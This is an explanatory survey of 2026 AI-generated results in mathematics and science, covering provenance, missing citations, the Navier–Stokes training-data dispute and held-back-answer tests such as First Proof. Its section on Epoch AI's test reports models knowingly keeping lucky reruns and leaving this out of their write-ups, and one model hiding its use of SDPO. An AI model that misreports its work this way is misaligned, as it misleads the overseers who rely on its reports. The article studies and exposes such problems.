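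| The 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication | Alman and Li (2026) | OpenAI released no summary |
| Kakeya sets, which contain a unit segment in every direction | Rios and Sawyer | OpenAI released no summary |
| Serre's positivity conjecture in algebra | Suslin and Voevodsky | OpenAI released no summary |

Xie calls this pattern "rediscovery without citation", but that name doesn't fit the first two cases, because a model that cited a paper six times while reasoning had not independently rediscovered its idea. The reference disappeared between the reasoning and the manuscript, and OpenAI has not shown at which stage. Even a partial provenance record was useful in these cases. OpenAI released summaries for only ten families, so outsiders can't compare the reasoning with the manuscript for most of the release.

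The plasma result is an example of a new theorem with missing credit. The equations describe charged particles that move at nearly the speed of light and create the fields that push them. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth solution could break down because some particle's momentum becomes infinite in a finite time. The proof bounds the total push on a particle over a short interval rather than the force at every instant, an idea that Christophe Cheverry and Slim Ibrahim had already published. The new part is an estimate of how long a particle's momentum takes to double. After n doublings, the next one takes at least a constant divided by n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long, and the momentum stays finite. If the minimum time were a constant divided by n², the sum would be finite and the argument would fail.

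The main result in OpenAI's manuscript on Naimark's problem was not new. Naimark's problem is whether a certain property picks out one familiar type of operator algebra. In 2004, Charles Akemann and Nik Weaver found a counterexample that needed an extra axiom of set theory, and OpenAI's model constructed one without it. But on 22 September, two days before the date on OpenAI's manuscript, R. Tanaka had posted a counterexample that also avoided the axiom, and had determined the size of the algebra more precisely. The manuscript acknowledges this. The two-day difference makes it plausible that the model worked independently, so the case may still be good evidence of its ability.

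Xie's summary table nevertheless lists Tanaka's preprint as an uncited ancestor, which contradicts the survey's own entry on the problem. Errors like this are a reason to treat the count of ten as rough, and it could also be too low because the search may have missed other ancestors. For some of the second group of 21 families, the model relied on papers it retrieved directly and on its background knowledge, without a new search. Xie warns that a device in a 1980s Russian paper or an unpublished talk could have been missed, and calls all the grades provisional. A later mathematical review, done with help from GPT-6, did not repeat every search.

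The choice of families adds another bias. Famous problems attract specialists who know the literature, so someone is relatively likely to notice uncited work on them. The other 334 families include many improvements to existing bounds, where the main risk is an outdated baseline, as in the 4×4 matrix case. Xie did not examine these systematically, so the grades from the 38 families can't be generalized to the whole release.

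### The Unique Games proof and the 9/4 bound

Two of the most prominent results in the release show how the question of novelty can change when the theorem itself is clearly new.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about networks whose nodes must each receive a label. Each link has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. Khot conjectured that it is computationally hard to tell networks in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied from networks in which almost none can. Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a related theorem in 2018, but a full proof needed a test that honest answers almost always pass and dishonest ones almost always fail.

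Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed more complicated tests for this purpose in 2018 but could not fit them into the rest of the proof. The model kept the simpler type of test and changed the random errors the test introduces. It hid a small set of labels inside a much larger space, so that the errors rarely change an honest answer but expose dishonest ones. The 2018 theorem applies without modification. Xie found no precedent for the construction and graded it new.

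Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the construction completely new, which agrees with the AI reading. Her judgement is stronger evidence of novelty than a literature search that finds no precedent. According to OpenAI's reasoning summary, the model reached the conjecture as a step towards answering a different question about approximation algorithms. Nobody had suggested the conjecture as the target in that prompt, which is modest evidence of autonomy.

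The bound of 9/4, or 2.25, on the exponent of matrix multiplication is easier to compare with earlier results, since the previous record was far higher, at about 2.371. The proof is only 13 pages long and relies on a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s. He showed that one can bound the exponent without finding an algorithm, by studying every member of a family of abstract size measures for multiplication problems.

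The model applied these measures to the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes 2a − 1 multiplications. For a measure that assigns n×n matrix multiplication a size of n³ᵗ, this limits the size P of the polynomial problem:

P ≤ (2a − 1)^(1/t)

The new part of the proof is an inequality showing that P is at least a^(4/3). For large a, this is compatible with the upper bound on P only if 1/t is at least 4/3, so t is at most 3/4 and 3t is at most 9/4. Since this is true of every measure, the exponent is at most 9/4. The argument does not produce a runnable algorithm.

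Xie found no earlier use of this combination of tools for such a bound, but identified a 2026 paper by Josh Alman and Li as the template for part of the argument. Alman and Li had used a similar calculus for a narrower purpose, and OpenAI's paper does not cite them. The missing citation would not change the record, but it affects how to describe the achievement, because the model may have supplied a decisive inequality within an approach people had just developed.

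### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October, OpenAI announced its next large result, a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a positive mass (the "mass gap"), remained open.

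OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists instead of publishing it, Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the group. The other members were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, a co-author of the official statement of the prize problem. In a statement on 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and theorems in the Lean version matched the standard ones.

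Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the committee had affirmed the Lean version of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof by 12 November, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

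In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues added that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". Nobody had proved the existence of the theory before, and the committee did not suggest otherwise. However, the finding reduces how much of the construction one can attribute to the model. The statement does not name the earlier work, so a reader cannot tell whether the model filled a small gap in an existing programme or supplied most of the proof.

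The committee's approach made attribution harder to check. A few people who understand the definitions can check correctness, but checking attribution benefits from many readers, since the person who recognizes a borrowed idea is often the one who had it. While the written proof was secret, only five people could compare it with the literature and their own memories. The August results were public, and specialists identified the 2016 and 2019 papers on non-sofic groups within days.

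Douglas and colleagues acknowledged the controversy over withholding the material. They argued that a short, fixed delay lets reviewers publish a proof together with an account of what it establishes, and they thought the weakness in the formal theorem and the missing credit showed why this was useful. But they said that the people who apply such a policy should not be the ones who set it, and that physicists should discuss it openly, preferably through a professional society. Until then, they would not delay any releases. They released all the remaining material that day, marked it as unassessed, listed the problems they already knew of, and said they would recruit experts to help judge its correctness and attribution.

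## Navier–Stokes and the problem of unpublished human work

A literature search cannot show whether unpublished work influenced a model. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had posted closely related results. They had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, throughout the project, and Buckmaster wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts.

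### What each group proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time.

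Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official problem statement, which accepts a proof of any of four alternatives. A and B say that flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, in unlimited space and in periodic space respectively. C and D say that a flow can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. This doesn't refute A or B, which concern only flows without a force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* notes that most experts leave the force out when they state the problem, so some may feel that OpenAI solved it through a loophole.

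The force must stay smooth up to and including the moment of breakdown. Without this requirement, one could choose any flow and define f as whatever makes the equation true. Two simpler equations show why the requirement is hard to meet. Let the speed be u = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In the equation u′ = −u + f, the force would have to be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which is also infinite at t = 1. In the equation u′ = u² + f, the terms u′ and u² are both 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and no force is needed. The agents had to find a flow for which the terms of the Navier–Stokes equations become infinite but cancel closely enough to leave a smooth remainder.

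In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, this flow is a vortex whose core gets thinner as it spins faster. When the time left before breakdown falls by a factor of 10,000, the core's radius shrinks by a factor of 100 and its speed rises by a factor of 100 to 110. The core's energy falls by a factor of at least 75 because so little fluid remains. Joining the core to the calmer fluid outside would take an infinite force in the ring between them, so the proof adds fine ripples to the ring. A tiny smooth force starts each ripple, the vortex amplifies it, and the momentum the ripples carry replaces the infinite force.

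The results differ in their equations and in the force they allow:

| Result | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by 2023 | Euler | not smooth |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, August 2026 | Euler | smooth |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Euler | none |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | smooth |
| Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, November 2026 | Euler | none |
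| Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 2026 | Navier–Stokes | none |

The last result would refute alternative A. It depends on a numerical calculation that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released by 21 November, according to Faisal's *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026).

### The earlier work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Since 2013, most researchers looking for a breakdown have simulated a promising flow on a computer and then tried to prove that a true solution lies close to it. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needs no computer. He and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, build a flow from infinitely many layers, each finer than the last. Tao (2026) explains that the coarse layers amplify the fine ones exponentially, so each new layer takes over the motion just in time to amplify the next.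 The fine layers barely affect the coarse ones, which keeps the calculation manageable.

The force in each layer is smooth, but the total can be rough. As an invented example, suppose layer n has ripples of width 2⁻ⁿ and needs a force of size 4⁻ⁿ. Each derivative multiplies the size by about 2ⁿ, because finer ripples are steeper. In layer 10, the force is about a millionth and its first derivative about a thousandth, but its second derivative is about 1, as in every other layer. The total force can therefore be differentiated once but not twice. For the total to be smooth, the force must shrink from layer to layer faster than any power of the ripples' width, for example like 2 to the power −n².

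Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's force for the Euler equations had roughly one and a half derivatives. *Vorticity blow-up for the 2D incompressible non-homogeneous Euler equations* (Córdoba, Laín-Sanclemente and Martínez-Zoroa, May 2026) still relied on a force with only about 1.15 derivatives to produce blow-up in a two-dimensional fluid of varying density. Buckmaster and Alpöge advanced on this work by making the force smooth, with infinitely many derivatives. They did the same for two related systems. *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, their paper on one of these systems, credits the earlier programme in the first line of its abstract.

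Buckmaster insists that neither he, Alpöge nor a language model invented the approach, and he thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. This credit matters to the dispute because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier papers were public, so they may explain similarities between OpenAI's proof and Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work.

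OpenAI's agents almost certainly had access to those papers too, since they could read a stored copy of the internet. Yet the Navier–Stokes paper that OpenAI released on 8 September had 16 references, but none to Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. By 13 September the paper placed its construction in their line of work, as Popular AI (2026) describes in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*. OpenAI's separate paper on the Euler equations sets out their forced result in detail. A reader of the first version of the Navier–Stokes paper would have overestimated how much the agents had done from scratch.

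### Two accounts of early September

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's version of events, and Buckmaster published his own statement with the pair's results.

| Date (2026) | Event | According to |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their forced Euler result | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | Lean accepts the proof | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
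| 1 September | OpenAI researchers hear that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and launch their agents | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents find the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the launch | OpenAI |
| 6 September | Lean accepts OpenAI's proof, and OpenAI speaks to Buckmaster | both |
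| 7 September, 11:58 p.m. in New York | Buckmaster and Alpöge post their results early | Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI releases its proof | both |

The two sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing a rumour but disagree about what the rumour contained. Buckmaster believes that information about the pair's method had reached OpenAI, and that the company then concentrated on forced flows, a route that few other people were pursuing. He says that OpenAI first told him its model had simply received the problem statement, but that he learned during the conversation that a whole team had been working on it, starting with the unforced problem and using an enormous amount of computing. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster writes that OpenAI did not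 answer this question but told him the model did not look up user data.

OpenAI says its researchers believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes and contacted them on 6 September to offer a joint release that recognized their priority. It says the researchers learned only then that the result was about the forced Euler equations. OpenAI also says that it offered to show the pair all its prompts, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

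The conversations also went badly over authorship. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge, who works for a competitor, left off a paper about the Navier–Stokes result. The allegation is about how OpenAI treated the pair and has little bearing on where the proof came from. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the pair's data.

### Ways in which the unpublished work could have mattered

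Mathematicians have worried most about the possibility that OpenAI trained on the pair's drafts. According to OpenAI's help pages, the company may train on what people type into its services for individuals, including Codex, unless they opt out. Popular AI notes that business products are exempt by default, so whether OpenAI could have used the drafts depends on the pair's accounts and settings. The dates do not rule out such training. The breakthrough came 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model, and the company switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through their work. The pair's earlier drafts had been in Codex for much longer.

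In its first statement, OpenAI called this unlikely but added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. De-identification protects users' privacy by removing names and account details, but it leaves the mathematics intact. A few drafts would still be a tiny fraction of a model's training data, and a model trained on a text once usually can't reproduce it. The model might learn that a certain route is promising, but there is no direct evidence that this happened. Popular AI attributes the quoted sentence to OpenAI's "initial account", so the company may have reworded it since, but a firmer denial would be weak evidence without records to support it.

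It is easier to assess whether the agents found the pair's work by searching. The papers went online two days after the agents finished, so an ordinary web search could not have found them. According to The Next Web, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that no people or AI systems searched user data to solve the problem. Someone with the agents' logs could confirm this. His denial does not cover training, which would have happened before the agents started.

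The rumour is the only influence that OpenAI acknowledges. It was wrong about Navier–Stokes, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved, but it helped persuade the company to spend what Bubeck estimated at several million dollars on computing. OpenAI gave the A and B versions and the C and D versions to separate groups of agents. If it had divided the agents evenly, a reliable tip that C and D were the versions to prove would have saved about half of the computing. Mathematicians already widely expected that a smooth force could cause a breakdown, as Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. A tip about the method would have helped far more, since there are many more methods to try than versions. It's also unclear whether anyone told the agents that the problem was solvable, which could matter because Barreto and Price found that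 GPT-5.2 made little headway on problems they described as unsolved.

Finally, people decided where to direct the effort. After about 100 agents had solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on, including to the group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof. Someone who knew the pair were using forced flows could have favoured insights that pointed that way, perhaps unintentionally. OpenAI argues that C and D are in the official problem statement, so nobody needed a leak to try them. Dated prompts would show whether the emphasis changed after the rumour, but OpenAI's public account does not include them.

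### What a comparison of the proofs could show

OpenAI argues that the proofs "differ significantly". This is most convincing for the Euler equations, where its result involves no external force and, according to Bubeck, uses totally different means. Breakdown without a force is also the stronger kind of result, because it counts as breakdown under a smooth force that happens to be zero. The argument is weaker for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's method was similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American.

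Similarity is weak evidence of a leak when both groups could have learned the same published method. Close dates are also weak evidence by themselves. On 8 September, Tao pointed out that a third group had "by sheer coincidence" just released independent work on the unforced Euler problem, which used numerical methods to find a promising candidate for a breakdown. A better test is to look for a step that appears in the pair's private drafts and in OpenAI's proof but nowhere in the literature, such as the same unusual choice of ripple. Finding one would be strong evidence of influence, while finding none would make direct copying less likely but would not rule out a hint about the general approach.

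Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have made this comparison or examined the training data. Independent work since September has been about the mathematics. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, give a self-contained proof of the theorem, so readers can check it without relying on the Lean statement whose wording people had disputed. They credit OpenAI with two ideas they reuse: a way to change the vortex in one region without disturbing the rest, and conditions under which two families of ripples can supply the missing momentum. These ideas would be a good place to start a comparison with the drafts, because specialists have already singled them out as important.

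### The human side also used AI

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Progress was slow for most of a year, then quick in August. Buckmaster called the first language-model proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". After Lean accepted the proof, the two tried to understand it and make it readable. They had not finished when they decided to release their work, and Buckmaster apologized that the Euler paper was "AI slop".

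This makes "unknown to human experts" harder to apply. When OpenAI launched its agents, two people already had a correct proof that a smooth force can make an Euler flow develop a singularity, so that theorem was unpublished prior work. It is less clear whether the ideas in the proof were human knowledge, because the two were still working out what those ideas were. If OpenAI did train on the Codex sessions, the new model would have learned partly from the output of an older OpenAI model.

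The Navier–Stokes theorem was new even compared with the pair's private work. They had a proof of an easier version with weaker friction, but it had not yet been fully checked in Lean. The dispute is therefore about how much of the route to the theorem OpenAI's agents found by themselves. The pair's work offers a rough comparison because it shows how far two experts could get with less capable models. But it is a poor control because the pair had a different budget, used expert judgement, and aimed at a different theorem.

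### What a provenance record would have to contain

In the anonymous essay *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a Belgian researcher objects that the Navier–Stokes paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. This hides who or what supplied the strategy and the intermediate steps. A list of contributors would help, but it would not show what the model had learned before anyone prompted it. To settle a case like this one, a provenance record would need to contain:

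1. The data used to train each version of the model, with dates, and including de-identified user data. An auditor needs to be able to search it for mathematical content as well as exact wording, because a lemma can survive a change of notation.
2. Every prompt, with its time and author, including those that Codex wrote and the summaries it passed between groups.
3. The number of agents working on each problem and each alternative over time, which would show whether OpenAI moved towards forced flows after the rumour. Its statement that it tried all the open Millennium problems is a start.
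4. Everything the agents searched for, opened or received from other agents.
5. What the researchers had heard about outside work, from whom and when. No log of the model's activity would capture this.
6. The human side's own dated drafts, Codex sessions and account settings. Without these, an auditor would not know what to look for.

If OpenAI has kept the versions of the model it used, an auditor could test how well they predict passages from the pair's drafts that never became public, and how well they predict passages from similar unpublished work that OpenAI's services had never received. Clearly better predictions of the pair's passages would suggest that the drafts had reached the model. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that they had not, because a model can learn an idea in training without learning its wording. Rerunning the whole effort with a version trained without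 user data would be a more direct test, but one run would cost millions of dollars and might succeed or fail by chance.

OpenAI would not want competitors to see its training data, and mathematicians may not want to give unpublished ideas to the company they suspect of using them. Letting a neutral examiner see both sides' files would avoid this problem, provided that each side saves them before there is a dispute.

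## Tests whose answers the model could not have seen

Laboratories rarely release provenance records, so checkers usually have to work out afterwards what a model might have copied. They can instead test the model on a question with a held-back answer, one that humans know but the model could not have seen, because the answer is unpublished or came out after the model's training ended.

A model that reaches a held-back answer has independently rediscovered it, which is evidence of ability but not new knowledge. Only the model's method can be new, if the human authors had not thought of it.

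### First Proof's first batch

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research and invited anyone to try AI systems on them. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that AI systems had become so good at searching the literature and rephrasing questions that it was hard to tell solving a problem from looking it up. They therefore chose questions that one of them had already solved, with a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form, so that the answers were fixed in advance but hidden, and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

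Preparing the test also exposed some questions to AI companies. The group tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models, partly to check for existing answers they didn't know about. They opted out of training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. They read OpenAI's terms as allowing it to keep de-identified chats for longer, and the Navier–Stokes dispute is about that kind of data.

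The precautions also did not cover an older leak. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reported that the Fields medallist Martin Hairer had overlooked a partial proof of his own problem that was on his website. People found an archived copy on the Wayback Machine within days.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on First Proof's ten questions and claimed six correct answers. It later lowered this to at least five after feedback from experts, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). Google DeepMind said its own agent had also solved six, according to a majority of the experts it consulted. First Proof confirmed none of these scores, because it had not planned to grade the answers.

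OpenAI's model also had some human help with its score. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, points out that one prompt included the advice "Try using a BSS barrier type argument". BSS stands for Joshua Batson, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava, who invented the technique. Spielman and Srivastava are also on the First Proof team. By Gowers's measure of difficulty, naming the right technique is a long hint. GPT-5.2 Pro had also apparently solved some of the questions before the team published them.

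### The second batch

The organizers found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to vet, and often could not tell how much people had helped, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. For the second batch they ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *First Proof Second Batch*:

1. Mathematicians submitted solved but unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They also wrote a statement, before any testing, about how new their argument was and how long it had taken.
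2. They tried the problems on several models through a service that kept no data. The organizers dropped one problem because a model reduced it at once to a published result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. No model solved any of the final ten.
3. Each system got all ten problems, 24 hours and no human help, on a machine that First Proof controlled. Only systems built on publicly available models could enter.
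4. Two or three specialists graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it.

Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem from a single prompt, at a total cost of $117. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly in Zurich, passed six problems, counting "minor revisions" as a pass. It lost a seventh because of an error in OpenAI's service. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, passed five each, and Princeton's harness, which had technical faults during its run, passed one. Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system.

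The contributors' statements make it possible to compare these results with human effort:

| Problem | Time the contributors spent | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | a few hours | 4 |
| 1 (computability) | several days | 3 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | about two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
| 5 (random differential equations) | four to five weeks | 1 |
| 6 (lattices) | four to five months, over several attempts | 2 |

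The time humans needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to how hard it would be for AI systems. Two mathematicians needed months for problem 6, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly, but no system made substantial progress on problem 4. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 4 relied on a theorem equivalent to the problem itself. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

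The scores don't estimate the share of research questions that AI can answer. The organizers had removed problems that the models found easy, and every remaining problem was known to have a short solution, whereas nobody knows whether an open problem has one. Four of the ten problems also included the statement to prove. In the unit distance problem, by contrast, much of the difficulty was in suspecting that the conjecture was false.

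### A proof translated from a published one

Problem 2 shows how much a model can still draw on existing work when the answer is secret. A strip of paper one unit wide can be twisted and joined into a smooth Möbius band only if it is longer than √3 units. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved this conjecture in a 2025 paper, after working on it intermittently for about four years. It had been open for almost 50 years.

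For First Proof, Schwartz changed the question. Paper does not stretch, but in the new version the strip consists of triangles, and each triangle's side along the edge of the strip gets shorter while its other two sides get longer. The smallest possible length is still √3, but his published theorem does not cover this case. A system would have to find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant and adapt its argument to the new version. Schwartz estimated that a good graduate student who knew his paper could do the second fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years.

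Three of the four systems solved the problem, and all three translated his argument. ProofCouncil's solution adapted parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The Los Angeles harness used the same labels and cited older papers on the subject but not his. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited him only as background for a different part of the proof. The referees still passed all three, because the rules did not allow them to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however poor its citations.

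Each pass therefore shows modest transfer, since the method came from a closely related problem. The organizers found that the systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results. Even when an answer is kept secret, a system can still copy from the most similar published result.

ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 is much better evidence of ability. The problem concerns an equation for heat spreading along a rod under random noise, with an additional push concentrated at a single value. The question was whether the system can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The contributors had already proved that it can't, but ProofCouncil proved this by a different route and also established a somewhat stronger result, so its proof added to human knowledge. All three referees judged the proof essentially flawless.

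### Higher scores in October

First Proof tested the third batch in early October 2026 and allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer now scored lower than no answer. A proof with a correctness score of at least 0.5 counted as correct.

| System | Built mainly on | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
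| GPT-6 Astra, single prompt | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege submitted nothing for five of the problems, so its three correct answers came from five submissions. Each problem had a correct answer from at least one system.

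GPT-6 Astra alone serves as a rough control for ProofCouncil. First Proof (2026) gives ProofCouncil's cost as $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's as $36, so ProofCouncil solved two more problems for about fifty times the cost. First Proof also reports that each system solved two more problems than in the previous batch, though for ProofCouncil this is true only if its lost June run counts as a success. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the results into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed between batches.

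Attribution improved less than correctness. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Both systems and MerLean could search the web during the test, so a high correctness score does not show how much of a proof came from related literature.

These tests expire quickly because the answers become public. When *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the June solutions to test automatic graders, the experimenters had to block GitHub and the First Proof website, then check which pages the models had visited. They also had to rely on referee reports that anyone could now download. New problems are slow to produce. The organizers estimate that a typical mathematician solves only a few suitable ones a year, and each batch takes about 30 referees to grade. The next batch is due in January 2027.

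### Google's AI co-scientist and the phage islands

The most widely reported test with a held-back answer comes from biology. In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a question that his team had answered in laboratory work that was not yet published.

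Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage particle has a protein shell that carries DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter. Some bacteria contain stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, which use phages to spread. Penadés's team had found a family of islands that make their own shells but no tails. The team had also found identical islands in different species of bacteria and wanted to know how they had reached those species.

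After years of work, Penadés's team found that the islands leave the cell as shells without tails, then pick up tails from phages that infect other species. Google's co-scientist received the question and some background, and produced a ranked list of hypotheses in two days. The top one was that the islands interact with the tails of diverse phages and so widen the range of bacteria they can enter. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

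The objection is that he had already published most of the answer. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, a 2023 paper by his team, described the same islands, and New Scientist reported that the system had this paper. To get from there to the hypothesis, the system only had to infer that islands found in many species take tails from phages of many species.

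Penadés replied that the system had done something useful by joining the pieces. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist. His team had written the 2023 paper but had not taken the step, because they assumed that an island could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. This is good evidence that the step was not obvious to the people closest to the problem. But New Scientist suggested that the system may simply have missed that assumption, in which case it needed no special insight to avoid it.

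The reply and the objection can both be true. No one has shown that the co-scientist copied the unpublished answer, but it did not have to find the central idea of stolen tails. It combined existing ideas that were already close to the answer. The question also helped, because someone who knew the answer had chosen it and picked out the observation that mattered. Giving the same question and papers to microbiologists outside the team would show how hard the remaining step was.

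### Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI research by the research group Epoch AI that did not need secret answers. The testers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave the task to two models whose training had ended before the SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, and the models had no internet access.

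GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The score was the improvement they achieved as a share of SDPO's improvement, so a technique completely different from SDPO could have earned full marks.

By a generous assessment, Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. After the same running time, it reached 15%. The method seems to have come from earlier techniques that Sol knew. Epoch AI put Fable 5 at 2%, and Owen and Bye write that its technique failed to improve performance.

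Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun nearly identical training runs and kept good scores that arose by chance. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and its scores vary by about 2 points from run to run. The best of ten runs will then typically score about 53, an apparent gain of 3 points. The transcripts show that both models recognized that keeping the best runs would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both write-ups barely acknowledged existing methods, even where the models' reasoning showed they had started from them, so a reader relying on the write-ups alone would have overestimated the novelty of the work.

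The test was already becoming less valid before Epoch AI had finished writing it up, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had come out and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, but it had searched the code it was given for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

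In these contaminated runs, neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the original paper's result, and Fable 5 did not match it even when the testers gave it the full text. Knowing the idea was not enough to reproduce the result, so a low score in the clean test may reflect trouble with experiments as much as a lack of ideas. Testers who want to measure invention should always include a run in which the model has the answer, because the difference between the two scores measures how much the missing idea matters. Epoch AI's test has only one target, so it cannot show whether SDPO was unusually hard to match.

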